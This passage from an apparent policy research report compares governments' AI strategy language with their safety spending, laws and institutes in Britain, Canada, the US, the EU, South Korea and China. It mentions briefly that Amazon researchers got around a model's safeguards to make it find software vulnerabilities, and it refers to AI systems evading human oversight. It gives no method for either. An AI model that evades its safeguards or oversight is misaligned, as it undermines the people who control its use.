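The safety results depend on which commitments are counted. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, notes that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation, and the news service MLex also found the least progress there. Much of this regulatory work aims to help regulators speed up the adoption of AI, so slow progress on it isn't a sign of indifference to severe harm. The government also put £240 million into the AI Security Institute, which now has more than 100 researchers and has tested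 30 advanced models. This is among the most substantial safety work in any of the audits, and coders could easily miss it if their codebook files safety under regulation.

The table below compares the strictest completion rates with the governments' own.

| Plan | Who judged | What counted as done | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US orders and act, 2019–2020 | Lawrence and colleagues | public evidence, even if late | 12 of 45 (27%) |
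| US order of 2023, first 90 days | White House | its own report | 21 of 21 (100%) |
| US order of 2023, first 90 days | Stanford HAI | public evidence apart from the White House report | 11 of 21 (52%) |
| US AI Action Plan | Wilson Center | a finished public output | 7 of 103 (7%) |
| UK AI Opportunities Action Plan | UK government | its own report | 38 of 50 (76%) |

The tenfold gap between Britain and the United States doesn't show that Britain is ten times as good at carrying out its AI plans, because the audits rated different actions. Only the two rows on the 2023 order rate the same actions, and their results differ by 48 points solely because they used different judges and standards. A correlation between countries' safety scores and delivery rates like these would mostly reflect who did the auditing.

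A usable test would need one team to apply one standard to many countries and to rate safety promises separately. Auditors usually count all actions equally, so a government that kept all 18 of its promises about growth and neither of its 2 about safety would still score 90%. Because so much work on severe risks is confidential, the team would also need access to files and officials similar to what the French auditors had. Few governments are likely to give a foreign researcher that access.

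## Strategy language compared with spending on AI safety

Budgets are easier for outsiders to read than the files an auditor needs, and money is a common unit for comparing very different governments. To test whether governments that write more about AI safety also spend more on it, researchers first have to work out what each one spends, usually by piecing together budget lines that officials drew up for other purposes.

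### What to count

A reasonable rule is to count spending as AI safety, in the narrow sense, if its main purpose is to find, prevent or respond to severe harm from advanced AI. Safety institutes clearly qualify, as do grants for safety research. One example is the £5 million programme described in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, which offers up to £200,000 per project for work on preventing AI misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. But Britain's AI Security Institute runs that programme, probably from its own budget, so adding the programme's funding to the institute's might count the same money twice.

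Regulators' AI staff should count too, but their cost is hard to find. The 2025–26 accounts of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology show £34 million for the communications regulator Ofcom and £11 million for the data protection regulator, but not how much of either was spent on AI. Canada once gave a separate figure of C$5.1 million for the office of a planned AI and Data Commissioner, in a package worth about C$2.4 billion (Geist, 2024).

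Measures of AI safety spending should exclude general AI research. Britain, for example, has committed £1 billion to expanding the computing power available to researchers, but only a minority of them will use it to study safety.

A count of AI safety spending should also leave out most cyber defence, because hospitals need protection from hackers whether or not the hackers use AI. A fair argument for including it is that AI makes attacks easier, so better defences reduce the harm from its misuse, and defenders can use AI too. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two pilots using advanced models have helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. But by that argument nearly all cyber spending would count, and a ranking on AI safety would become a ranking of cyber budgets. It makes more sense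 to include only cyber spending to deal with AI systems that themselves get out of control.

### Britain's October 2026 package

These choices greatly change the total for Britain. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published four days before the budget, announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, along with money for biosecurity, cyber defence and British AI companies. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) puts the whole package at more than £700 million, including two items from budget day: £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls, and £24 million for cyber security in public services.

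| What a researcher counts | Running total | Share of £700m |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120m | 17% |
| plus the National Agentic Security Unit | £160m | 23% |
| plus the National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £325m | 46% |
| plus three cyber defence programmes | £479m | 68% |

The first two rows fit the narrow definition. Biosecurity is the hardest to classify. The initiative includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £65 million for tracking dangerous pathogens and developing medical countermeasures. Both would help if someone used an AI model to design a virus, which is one of the main fears about advanced AI. They would help just as much against a natural outbreak, so a government with no interest in AI risk could have good reasons to fund them. A researcher could defend either counting or excluding this spending, but would have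 to do the same for every country.

Journalists have already made some of these choices for their readers. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) adds up the items announced before budget day to get £621 million, of which £415 million is for security, and notes that the government never presented £621 million as a total. Counting the £415 million as safety spending would give a figure more than three times the amount for the institute.

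The biosecurity laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in support from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly as credits for using their models. This support doesn't come from the government, so it belongs in neither column. Counting it would also make a government look more committed because of support from the companies it is supposed to check.

### Canada's strategy

Canada's AI for All strategy, launched in June 2026, has the opposite balance of words and money. ISED, the country's innovation ministry, published the text as *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). The first of its six pillars is protecting Canadians and safeguarding democracy, and that chapter opens with the statement that Canada's ability to harness AI "begins with safety".

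BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending* (2026) itemises the C$2.3 billion. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gets C$50 million, about 2% of the total. The Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative gets C$500 million, and a fund that helps companies pay for computing power gets C$700 million.

The plan's figures are in Canadian dollars, although some outlets, including The Next Web, wrote "$2.3bn" without saying so. McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, labels a US-dollar amount separately and converts it at C$1.25 to the US dollar. Reading the plan's figures as US dollars would overstate them by a quarter or more.

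Estimates of the package's size also differ. A government spokesperson told CFJC Today that new and expanded funding comes to C$2.3 billion. iPhone in Canada's *Behind Ottawa’s New $2.9 Billion AI Bet* (2026) gives a figure of C$2.86 billion for new money, and C$6.6 billion including money already announced. The institute's share of these totals is 2.2%, 1.7% and 0.8%, respectively.

How spending is classified can change the Canadian figure as much as the British one. McLauchlan's article groups the safety institute with three national AI research institutes and reports more than C$200 million for all four. That total includes C$130 million for commercialising research, including support for start-up founders. A researcher who counted the whole total as safety research would overstate safety research funding about fourfold.

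### Text and money side by side

The table compares safety institute funding with the strategy text of four governments. The American and Singaporean funding was not part of an AI package, so the table gives no package share for either.

| Government | Safety institute funding | AI package | Share | Place of safety in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, June 2025 | £240m over four years | £2bn | 12% | a minor subject in a plan about growth |
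| UK, October 2026 | £120m extra | over £700m | 17% | last of three aims in the opening, first section of the body |
| Canada, April 2024 | C$50m | C$2.4bn | 2% | a list of spending, without a new strategy |
| Canada, June 2026 | C$50m extra | C$2.3bn | 2% | first of six pillars |
| United States, fiscal year 2024 | up to $10m | none | – | two subjects in the 2025 action plan, which has 103 recommendations |
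| Singapore, 2022 | S$50m | none | – | a "trusted environment" is one of ten enablers in the 2023 strategy |

The 2025 British figures come from that year's Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that £240 million of the £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan was for the institute. Highways Magazine reports that the £2 billion covers 2026–27 to 2029–30. The earlier Canadian figures come from *Canada Looking to Maintain “Competitive Edge” in AI with $2.4 Billion Commitment*, a summary by the law firm Goodmans.

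The American and Singaporean figures are older and rougher. In its spending package for fiscal year 2024, the US Congress provided up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of today's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Stanford HAI estimates that the federal government spent $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, so $10 million is about 0.6% of an average year's spending. Singapore's S$50 million went to a Digital Trust Centre, which the government named as its AI safety institute two years later. The centre also works on privacy technology, so less than S$50 million went to AI safety in the narrow sense.

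The institute's share depends heavily on the total a researcher compares it with. DSIT counts the £240 million within its own research and development budget, which is £58.5 billion over the same four years. The institute gets 12% of the AI plan but only 0.4% of that budget.

Annual amounts are easier to compare. The £240 million comes to £60 million a year, or about $80 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Canada's plan runs for five years, according to Stan (2026) in *Canada unveils $2.3bn AI strategy with papal nudge on safety*. If the safety institute's C$50 million is spread evenly over that period, it would get C$10 million a year, or about $8 million. Britain would be spending roughly ten times as much with less than twice the population, even without its extra £120 million. Some of the money Canada announced in 2024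 may overlap with the new sum, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

### Announced, approved and spent

These figures all show announced or planned government spending. Parliament normally has to approve the money before a government can spend it, and the amount actually spent appears in the accounts a year or more later. Comparing one country's announcements with another's accounts will usually overstate the first country's spending relative to the second's.

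DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, a request to the British parliament to revise the department's budget partway through the year, shows a small difference between announced and budgeted spending. In March 2025 the government announced £42 million for AI Exemplars, a programme to test AI in public services. The department's main budget for the year did not include the money, and the revised budget included £40.5 million. The difference came from the Barnett formula, which adjusts the funding of the governments in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland when spending in England changes. The programme is unrelated to safety, but money for a safety institute goes through the same procedure.

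The gap between approved and actual spending can be larger. The National Audit Office (2025) found that DSIT spent £735.5 million less than parliament had approved for 2024–25. In 2025–26 it spent about £860 million less than its revised budget of £16.4 billion, though part of that budget was for accounting provisions that vary widely from year to year. That year it also postponed £180 million of spending on European programmes and £34.3 million on rural mobile coverage to later years.

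Outsiders can't easily tell whether the AI Security Institute had a similar shortfall, because the revised budget has no separate line for it and groups AI with broadband, Ofcom and the data protection regulator. The institute has also moved to the Cabinet Office, so a researcher who followed only DSIT's accounts might wrongly conclude that Britain had stopped paying for AI safety testing.

In 2024, Canada announced C$5.1 million for an AI and Data Commissioner, but the money was never used as planned. It depended on Bill C-27, which would have created the office and died when the governor general prorogued Parliament in January 2025. Because the office was never created, a coder who recorded a funded regulator from the 2024 announcement and a budget analyst who counted the money as safety spending would both have been wrong.

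### Where text and money agree

On the simplest measures, Canada puts safety first in its strategy but spends little on it, while Britain named its plan after AI's opportunities but spends a good deal on its safety institute. Canada would probably rank ahead by text, although Britain would rank ahead by spending. This shows that text scores can rank two similar democracies in the wrong order, but the comparison covers too few governments to show that text scores fail in general.

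The Canadian mismatch shrinks if a coder looks past the order of the pillars. According to the table of contents, the protection pillar is three pages long, and the next three are eight, six and eight. Only the first of the government's eleven expected outcomes is about protecting people from AI. That outcome mentions children, online harms, personal information and transparency but has no figure or date, while seven of the other ten have one or the other. Most of the pillar concerns safety in the broad sense, though BetaKit reports that Canada will also work with frontier AI companies and international partners to protect itself from advanced systems. A coder who counted only passages about protection from advanced systems would probably score the strategy at a few per cent at most, much closer to the institute's 2% of the money.

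The strategy's reasons for wanting safety fit the budget even better. ISED argues that people will adopt AI only if they trust it, and that AI's benefits come from adoption. On this reasoning, the government should fund only enough safety work to make Canadians confident using AI, and spend most of the money on adoption, skills and computing. That is roughly what it did. Coding why a government wants safety, as well as how often it mentions it, would have predicted the spending better than counting mentions alone.

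In the opening sentence of the October 2026 British announcement, the Treasury promises to unlock opportunities, scale up British AI firms and keep the country safe, in that order. But the section on AI security comes before the one on British companies, and its items make up two thirds of the £621 million. Coding the body of the text would therefore give a result closer to how the money is divided than coding the summary.

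Firm wording also gives some indication of whether a promise is funded. Prime Minister of Canada (2026), the official launch statement, promises to expand the safety institute's capacity to evaluate AI models, and the strategy allocates C$50 million for this. BetaKit and Stan both found few details on regulation, and the promised rules on labelling AI-generated content had no enforcement mechanism. Canada's promises therefore seem firmest where it had set aside money. A code for the strength of a promise is meant to capture this pattern, but the budget and the strategy came out together, so the pattern is not evidence that strategies predict later spending.

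### Three objections to judging governments by their budgets

A defender of text scores could argue that money is the worse measure. Testing AI models takes skilled people and computing time, but it costs far less than building data centres, so a government could take safety very seriously and still spend little on it. Measuring safety spending as a share of the AI budget makes this worse. If Canada had left the C$700 million for computing out of its plan, the safety institute's share would have risen from 2.2% to 3.1% with no increase in its funding. Salience has the same defect, because it rises when a government cuts other topics from its strategy.

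The objection applies more to shares of spending than to amounts, because good testing may be expensive. The British institute has warned that cheaper tests can understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An institute with a tenth of the money can still read developers' own reports or repeat published tests, but it will probably miss dangerous abilities that appear only when testers spend heavily on computing.

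Regulation is a stronger objection to measuring commitment by spending. A law can force companies to test their models and report accidents, mostly at their own expense. The C$5.1 million for Canada's commissioner was about 0.2% of its 2024 package, yet the office would have enforced a law covering the whole industry. In the October 2026 Cabinet Office statement, British ministers considered changing a cyber security bill to deal with AI systems that evade human oversight, and looked at ways to identify and report serious incidents and near misses. These measures could matter more than another £100 million for testing, and a comparison of budgets would miss them. But so far the ministers have only promised to explore them, and that promise would score 1 out of 6 on the scale for the invented strategy.

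Spending also lags behind strategy documents. Britain published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, allocated the £240 million that June, and could start spending it in April 2026. Canada published its strategy in June 2026, before its autumn budget. Comparing either document with the same year's accounts would understate what the government meant to do. A fair test would compare each strategy with spending two or three years later, but by then a new government may have changed the plan.

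But a lag can't explain every gap, because money sometimes comes first or at almost the same time. The Cabinet Office announced work on incidents involving AI agents on 12 October 2026, and the budget sixteen days later included a £40 million unit for them. Hürriyet Daily News links the new safety money to security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models earlier in the year. Such incidents can lead ministers to write more about safety and spend more on it in the same month, so the two would rise together, much as American party platforms and federal budgets did.

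## Strategy language compared with laws and safety institutes

Rules cost a treasury very little, so a comparison of budgets misses much of what governments do about AI safety. A researcher can also ask four questions about each government: what its strategy promised on safety, what rules it enacted, which public body works on severe risks, and whether anyone can force a company to comply. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management is still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law, so the list of rules will be short for most countries.

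### The United States

America's 2025 action plan is mainly about growth, though it includes tests of advanced models for weapons risks, screening of DNA orders, and research on controlling AI systems. The plan, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), also states that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer". Congress has passed no general law on the most advanced models.

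The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. One clause says that nothing in that section of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On the six-point scale for the strength of a promise, the instruction to officials would score 5 because it has a firm verb, named officials and a deadline, even though no company would have to join the framework.

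Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model that the AI company Anthropic had released that week. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners for cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order barred access by foreign nationals, even inside the United States. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

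The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. The company no longer needed a licence, according to a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). A Wall Street Journal reporter told PBS that the controls were the first known case of the government in effect telling a leading AI company to shut off its models as unsafe for the public.

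OpenAI also changed its plans, releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners at the government's request. By 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank, which often criticizes the administration, argues that the export controls implicitly threatened every other developer, so the framework is voluntary in name only.

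When the order came out, commentators disagreed about whether its scheme was voluntary. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) faulted it on 5 June for not making the scheme mandatory. A commentator in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had argued from the start that the order really created an involuntary licensing regime, and cited the June events as proof. That reading predicted events better, but it required a guess about how officials would behave. The Manifesto Project tells its coders not to make such guesses, so a coder following its instructions would have recorded a voluntary scheme.

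The disclaimer was also a weaker promise than it looked. It covers only what one section of the order authorises, so it doesn't stop officials from using powers they hold under other laws, as the Commerce Department did. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the president couldn't lawfully have created mandatory licensing through the order without a basis in statute. The government therefore lost nothing by disclaiming that power.

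It is less clear whether the June interventions show commitment to safety. The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, the government gave up a lot to prevent very little harm. The Center for American Progress also raises the possibility that the government was retaliating, since the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. Retaliation is less likely to be the whole explanation, because a grudge against Anthropic would not account for the request to OpenAI.

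The action plan did predict some of what followed. It encouraged open models, which anyone can download and modify, and the finished framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found it still unpublished in mid-October. Only a small circle of people can therefore code the document that best describes American policy on advanced models. Other researchers should mark it as missing rather than zero.

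Researchers who code only national documents will also miss state laws. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares rules in several jurisdictions. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including weapons assistance and models that evade their developer's control. Developers must also report, within 24 hours, any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has passed a similar law with a 72-hour reporting deadline. Zhang and colleagues add that these laws generally stay valid unless Congress overrides them, despite the president's December 2025 order against state AI laws.

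### Britain and Canada

Britain's record looks better on institutions than on law. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised in a single sentence to regulate the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models and to ban sexually explicit deepfakes. After Labour won, the government said in the King's Speech only that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation for those developers. In October 2026, the AI minister said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), "We will legislate wherever necessary."

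This is the kind of weakening Zhu found in AI companies' safety policies. The manifesto named who would face binding rules, while the minister's sentence has a firm verb but lets the government decide whether any law is necessary. A coder who looked only at verbs would give both the top mark. The government acted on the deepfake half of the manifesto sentence. Narayan said he had banned the use of AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent. Britain has new binding rules on AI safety in the broad sense, but still lacked the promised law on the most powerful models when he spoke.

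Narayan also gave a reason for putting expertise before law. Parliament's laws to protect children in mills and factories achieved little until it created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors in 1833. On this view, Britain's AI Security Institute counts for more than a statute nobody can enforce. This is a good argument against ranking governments by the number of laws they pass. But the factory inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's consent, whereas the institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides access.

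The gap between strategy and law was wider in Canada. Bill C-27, introduced in June 2022, would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. It lapsed when Parliament was prorogued, more than a year before the 2026 strategy made protecting Canadians its first pillar. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2024, does research and has no regulatory powers.

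The date of the comparison matters a good deal for Canada and Britain. In 2024, a researcher could reasonably have described Canada as about to regulate AI and Britain as having just promised to. By late 2026, neither had a law on severe risks from advanced models. A bill before parliament is better evidence of intent than a paragraph in a strategy, but coders shouldn't count it as binding action until it passes.

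### The European Union

The EU's strategy text does not reflect its law well. Its main recent plan, the AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, is mostly about computing centres, data, skills and wider use of AI, so a coder would probably give it a low safety score. Yet the AI Act contains some of the world's most demanding binding rules on severe risks. Since August 2025, it has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

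Zhang and colleagues explain that companies may choose whether to sign the accompanying Code of Practice, but the duties in the Act are binding, and a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. The code covers weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must define risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. They must report within two days any incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. A coder who searched for "voluntary" would put the European code in the same category as the American framework, although only the European code is backed by a published law.

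The European Commission's AI Office supervises these companies, and from August 2026 the Commission could fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office has some of the clearest legal powers of any body that works on advanced AI.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, and the proposal would delay them to as late as December 2027 or August 2028. It did not change the timetable for the rules on systemic risks from general-purpose models. A government can therefore weaken its record on AI safety in the broad sense while keeping its rules on safety in the narrow sense, and a single score for the AI Act would hide this.

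### South Korea and China

South Korea's strategy and legislation match more closely. Its 2024 strategy aimed to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers and put safety and security last among four main projects. Parliament passed the AI Basic Act that December, and it took effect in January 2026. Much of the law also promotes the industry, but it requires companies to label AI-generated content, manage the risks of high-impact systems, and assess and reduce risks from models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

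Enforcement of South Korea's AI Basic Act is light. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is negligible for a large AI developer, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Under a binary code for "has a binding AI safety law", South Korea would score the same as the EU, where the maximum fine is hundreds of times larger. South Korea founded an AI safety institute in November 2024, and the Act gives it a legal basis.

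For China, the answer depends on how a researcher defines safety. The 2017 national plan aimed to develop AI safety assessment and control capabilities by 2025. Leaders have since used stronger language. In April 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues, Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. A national emergency plan that year listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Based on the text alone, China might score near the top.

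China's binding AI rules are strict, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that the current measures mainly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophic risks. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. This is closer to a licence than anything in the American executive order. To pass, companies must show that their models uphold core socialist values, avoid discrimination and respect individual rights.

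The documents that address catastrophic risks aren't binding. The AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, covers the spread of weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but it is only guidance. The main technical standard covers 31 categories of risk, from discrimination to unreliable service, and is recommended, not required. Seventeen leading companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require safety policies from developers, so they have a reason to stress the lack of binding rules, but the legal status of each document is easy to check.

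Chinese strategy documents overstate the country's binding action on severe risks, but a coder looking only for catastrophic risks would miss how much control the state has over AI releases. China's existing registration system could stop a dangerous model if regulators added a test for it.

| Government | Severe AI harm in the strategy | Binding rules on severe harm | Main specialist body | Who can compel companies |
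|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | tests and biosecurity in a plan for growth | no federal law, but export controls in June 2026 and two state laws | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department, through export controls |
| Britain | minor subject in a plan for growth | none specific to advanced models | AI Security Institute | nobody, for model testing |
| Canada | protection is the first pillar, mostly in the broad sense | none | Canadian AI Safety Institute | nobody, for model testing |
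| European Union | minor subject in a plan for growth | AI Act duties for the most capable models | AI Office | European Commission, through fines |
| South Korea | last of four main projects | AI Basic Act, with small fines | AI Safety Institute | science ministry, through fines |
| China | control and emergency response in official plans | pre-release assessment, mostly about content | several state-backed bodies | Cyberspace Administration |

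Canada and China have the most prominent safety language in the table, but neither has a binding rule aimed at severe harm from advanced models. The EU has one of the strongest such laws, but its strategy would score low on safety language. South Korea's strategy comes closest to matching its law.

### Institutes that changed their names

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States announced one the same month. In February 2025 the British body became the AI Security Institute. In June the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Both names lost the word "safety" within four months. Because both bodies kept running and at first only the word changed,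 the two cases offer a useful test of whether a government's wording reflects its commitment to safety.

The British government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It thus dropped parts of the broad definition of AI safety and kept the narrow one. The institute still does work under the old label, as its staff are part of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report.

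American observers disagreed about what it meant to rename the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift from reducing long-term risks towards innovation, speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. The official statements give a little support to both views. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that the centre would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That is close to the narrow definition of safety, though it leaves out loss of control. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would also pay more attention to AI's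 commercial potential.

For the next year, the work on severe risks continued and in some ways grew. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-CAISI-Google-Microsoft-xAI-May-2026* (2026). In June its researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards while the export controls were in force. On this evidence, MacKenzie's reading was more accurate.

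In June 2026 officials directed CAISI to stop publishing its reports, Gizmodo reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. The June executive order put the director of the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", and some officials thought a new group was taking over work that CAISI already did. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the administration to let CAISI resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that some results were still not being published.

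The halt was not complete. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, lists assessments published after June of Chinese models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. This fits the action plan quite well, since its drafters meant Chinese models when they told the centre to publish evaluations.

An observer could therefore learn little about the centre's work from its change of name. Testing increased in the year after "safety" was removed from the name, and the main restrictions came in June 2026 without another renaming. A researcher who recorded only whether a country has a safety institute would have missed these changes, including the most important one, which gave an intelligence agency the power to decide which models needed review.

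Germany plans a different arrangement for its institute. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the federal cyber security office would initially cover "security" and the network regulator would cover "safety". The German word *Sicherheit* means both, so coders working from a German text would have to infer which one is meant from the agency's name.

### What a count of "safety" would have recorded

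The word "safety" appears once in the body of America's action plan, in the phrase "safety-critical", and never in the June 2026 order. President Biden's 2023 order was titled *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). The Center for American Progress describes the 2023 order's rules for AI and cloud companies as small compared with what the Trump administration has assembled. A keyword count would therefore show American commitment to safety collapsing between 2023 and 2026, even though government control over the release of advanced models increased.

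Much of the drop in mentions of "safety" comes from a name change. The action plan mentions CAISI 17 times. If CAISI had kept its old name, and the drafters had written it out each time, a search would have found "safety" 18 times instead of once, with no change in policy. Names can also raise the count, since every reference to the Canadian AI Safety Institute adds a hit, however small the institute is.

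Searching for "security" as well would not solve the problem, because many of the word's dozens of appearances in the action plan concern data centres, chip exports or the names of government departments. A human coder would do much better. The plan's sections on biosecurity and on testing frontier models for national security risks contain seven recommended actions, and its section on interpretability and control (research into how AI systems work and how to keep them within limits) has three more. The plan has about 100 actions, so it would score 7% to 10%, depending on whether those last three count. That is modest but well above zero.

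Chinese texts cause the reverse problem. The word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a search for it would return passages on censorship, hacking and loss of control. A keyword ranking would understate American commitment and overstate China's, mainly because of vocabulary. Careful coding fixes this error, but it can't fix the larger one in the American case, because no public document announced that the government would shut off a commercial model.

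### What chosen cases can prove

An obvious objection is that striking mismatches are easy to find. Suppose researchers scored 50 countries on both text and action, and that the two scores had a correlation of 0.6, which would be a respectable result for a measure of this kind. If both scores follow a normal distribution, the share of country pairs that text puts in the wrong order is

1/2 − arcsin(0.6)/π ≈ 0.30

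If text scores had a correlation of about 0.6 with scores for laws and safety institutes, they would put about 360 of the 1,225 possible pairs of fifty countries in the wrong order. Even with a correlation of 0.9, about 175 pairs would be in the wrong order. There could therefore be many contrasts like Canada and the EU even if text scores worked fairly well overall. These cases are also easier to find because governments attract more commentary when their words and actions clash.

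The objection is right that six governments can't show how often text scores fail. The six are also unrepresentative, since they are mostly rich countries with large AI industries or well-known safety institutes. Most of the more than 80 governments with strategies have no law on advanced AI and no institute, so their text scores would vary while their action scores were all near zero. A ranking of those countries might be noisier than the six cases suggest.

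Individual cases can still show how the scores go wrong. The American intervention used powers that had nothing to do with the strategy. The Canadian bill died because of parliamentary timing, which the text could not have reflected. Britain weakened its promise each time it restated it. In China, the binding rules and the strongest safety language appear in different documents. Coders can correct for some of this by reading laws as well as strategies and recording each document's legal status, but they can't foresee an emergency order.

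Comparing every government's response to the same event avoids choosing cases for their contrast. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The newsletter techieray describes the responses over the following weeks. The European Commission backed a staged release and relied on cybersecurity duties that EU law already placed on model providers. The British Treasury issued a joint statement with the central bank and a financial regulator. Japan convened a task force for its financial sector, and South Korea set up a security committee. The United States followed with its June order and the export controls.

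A newsletter is a weak source, and one event about hacking is limited evidence of how governments would respond to a biological threat. Still, nobody chose these governments because their actions differed from their words, and their responses seem to depend more on the powers each already had than on its strategy's language. The EU had a law to apply, and the United States had export controls and jurisdiction over the companies. Britain and Japan had mostly statements and committees. A government with a high safety score but no legal power over any leading developer would probably have responded much as Britain and Japan did.

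## Country indices and statistical tests against outcomes

Comparing forty or a hundred countries might show how often strategy language misleads. Several teams already publish composite indices, which combine many measures into one score per country, and one of them focuses on AI safety.

### Inside the Global Index for AI Safety

*Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scored 40 countries from 0 to 100 on an index with six pillars. The United States came first with 76.0, followed by Britain (74.6) and China (72.7), and Peru came last with 15.8. Much of the team works at research institutes in Beijing. The researchers say the index is meant to help countries find their own gaps, not to divide them into models and laggards.

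| Pillar | What the team counted | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Governance environment | a United Nations cybersecurity index, and AI safety incidents in an OECD database | another index, accident counts |
| National institutions | safety institutes and similar bodies | institutions |
| Governance instruments | laws, and technical or policy frameworks | documents, present or absent |
| Research | papers and patents on AI safety | publications |
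| International participation | ten declarations, commitments and meetings | signatures and attendance |
| Existential safety | government plans (60%) and grades for companies (40%) | documents, another index |

The pillars contain 12 narrower measures, and only five record something a government itself did or wrote about AI: its institutions, laws, frameworks, international engagement and plans for existential risk. Other measures cover papers and patents, which scientists and companies produce, and a high incident count lowers a country's score whatever its government does.

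Companies and academics can also raise a country's score for international participation. The Chinese government took part in two of the five intergovernmental items on the list, while Chinese companies and researchers took part in all of the other five. The list includes the first meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes. Seven of the eight countries that attended get separate credit for having an institute, so the index partly counts the same fact twice.

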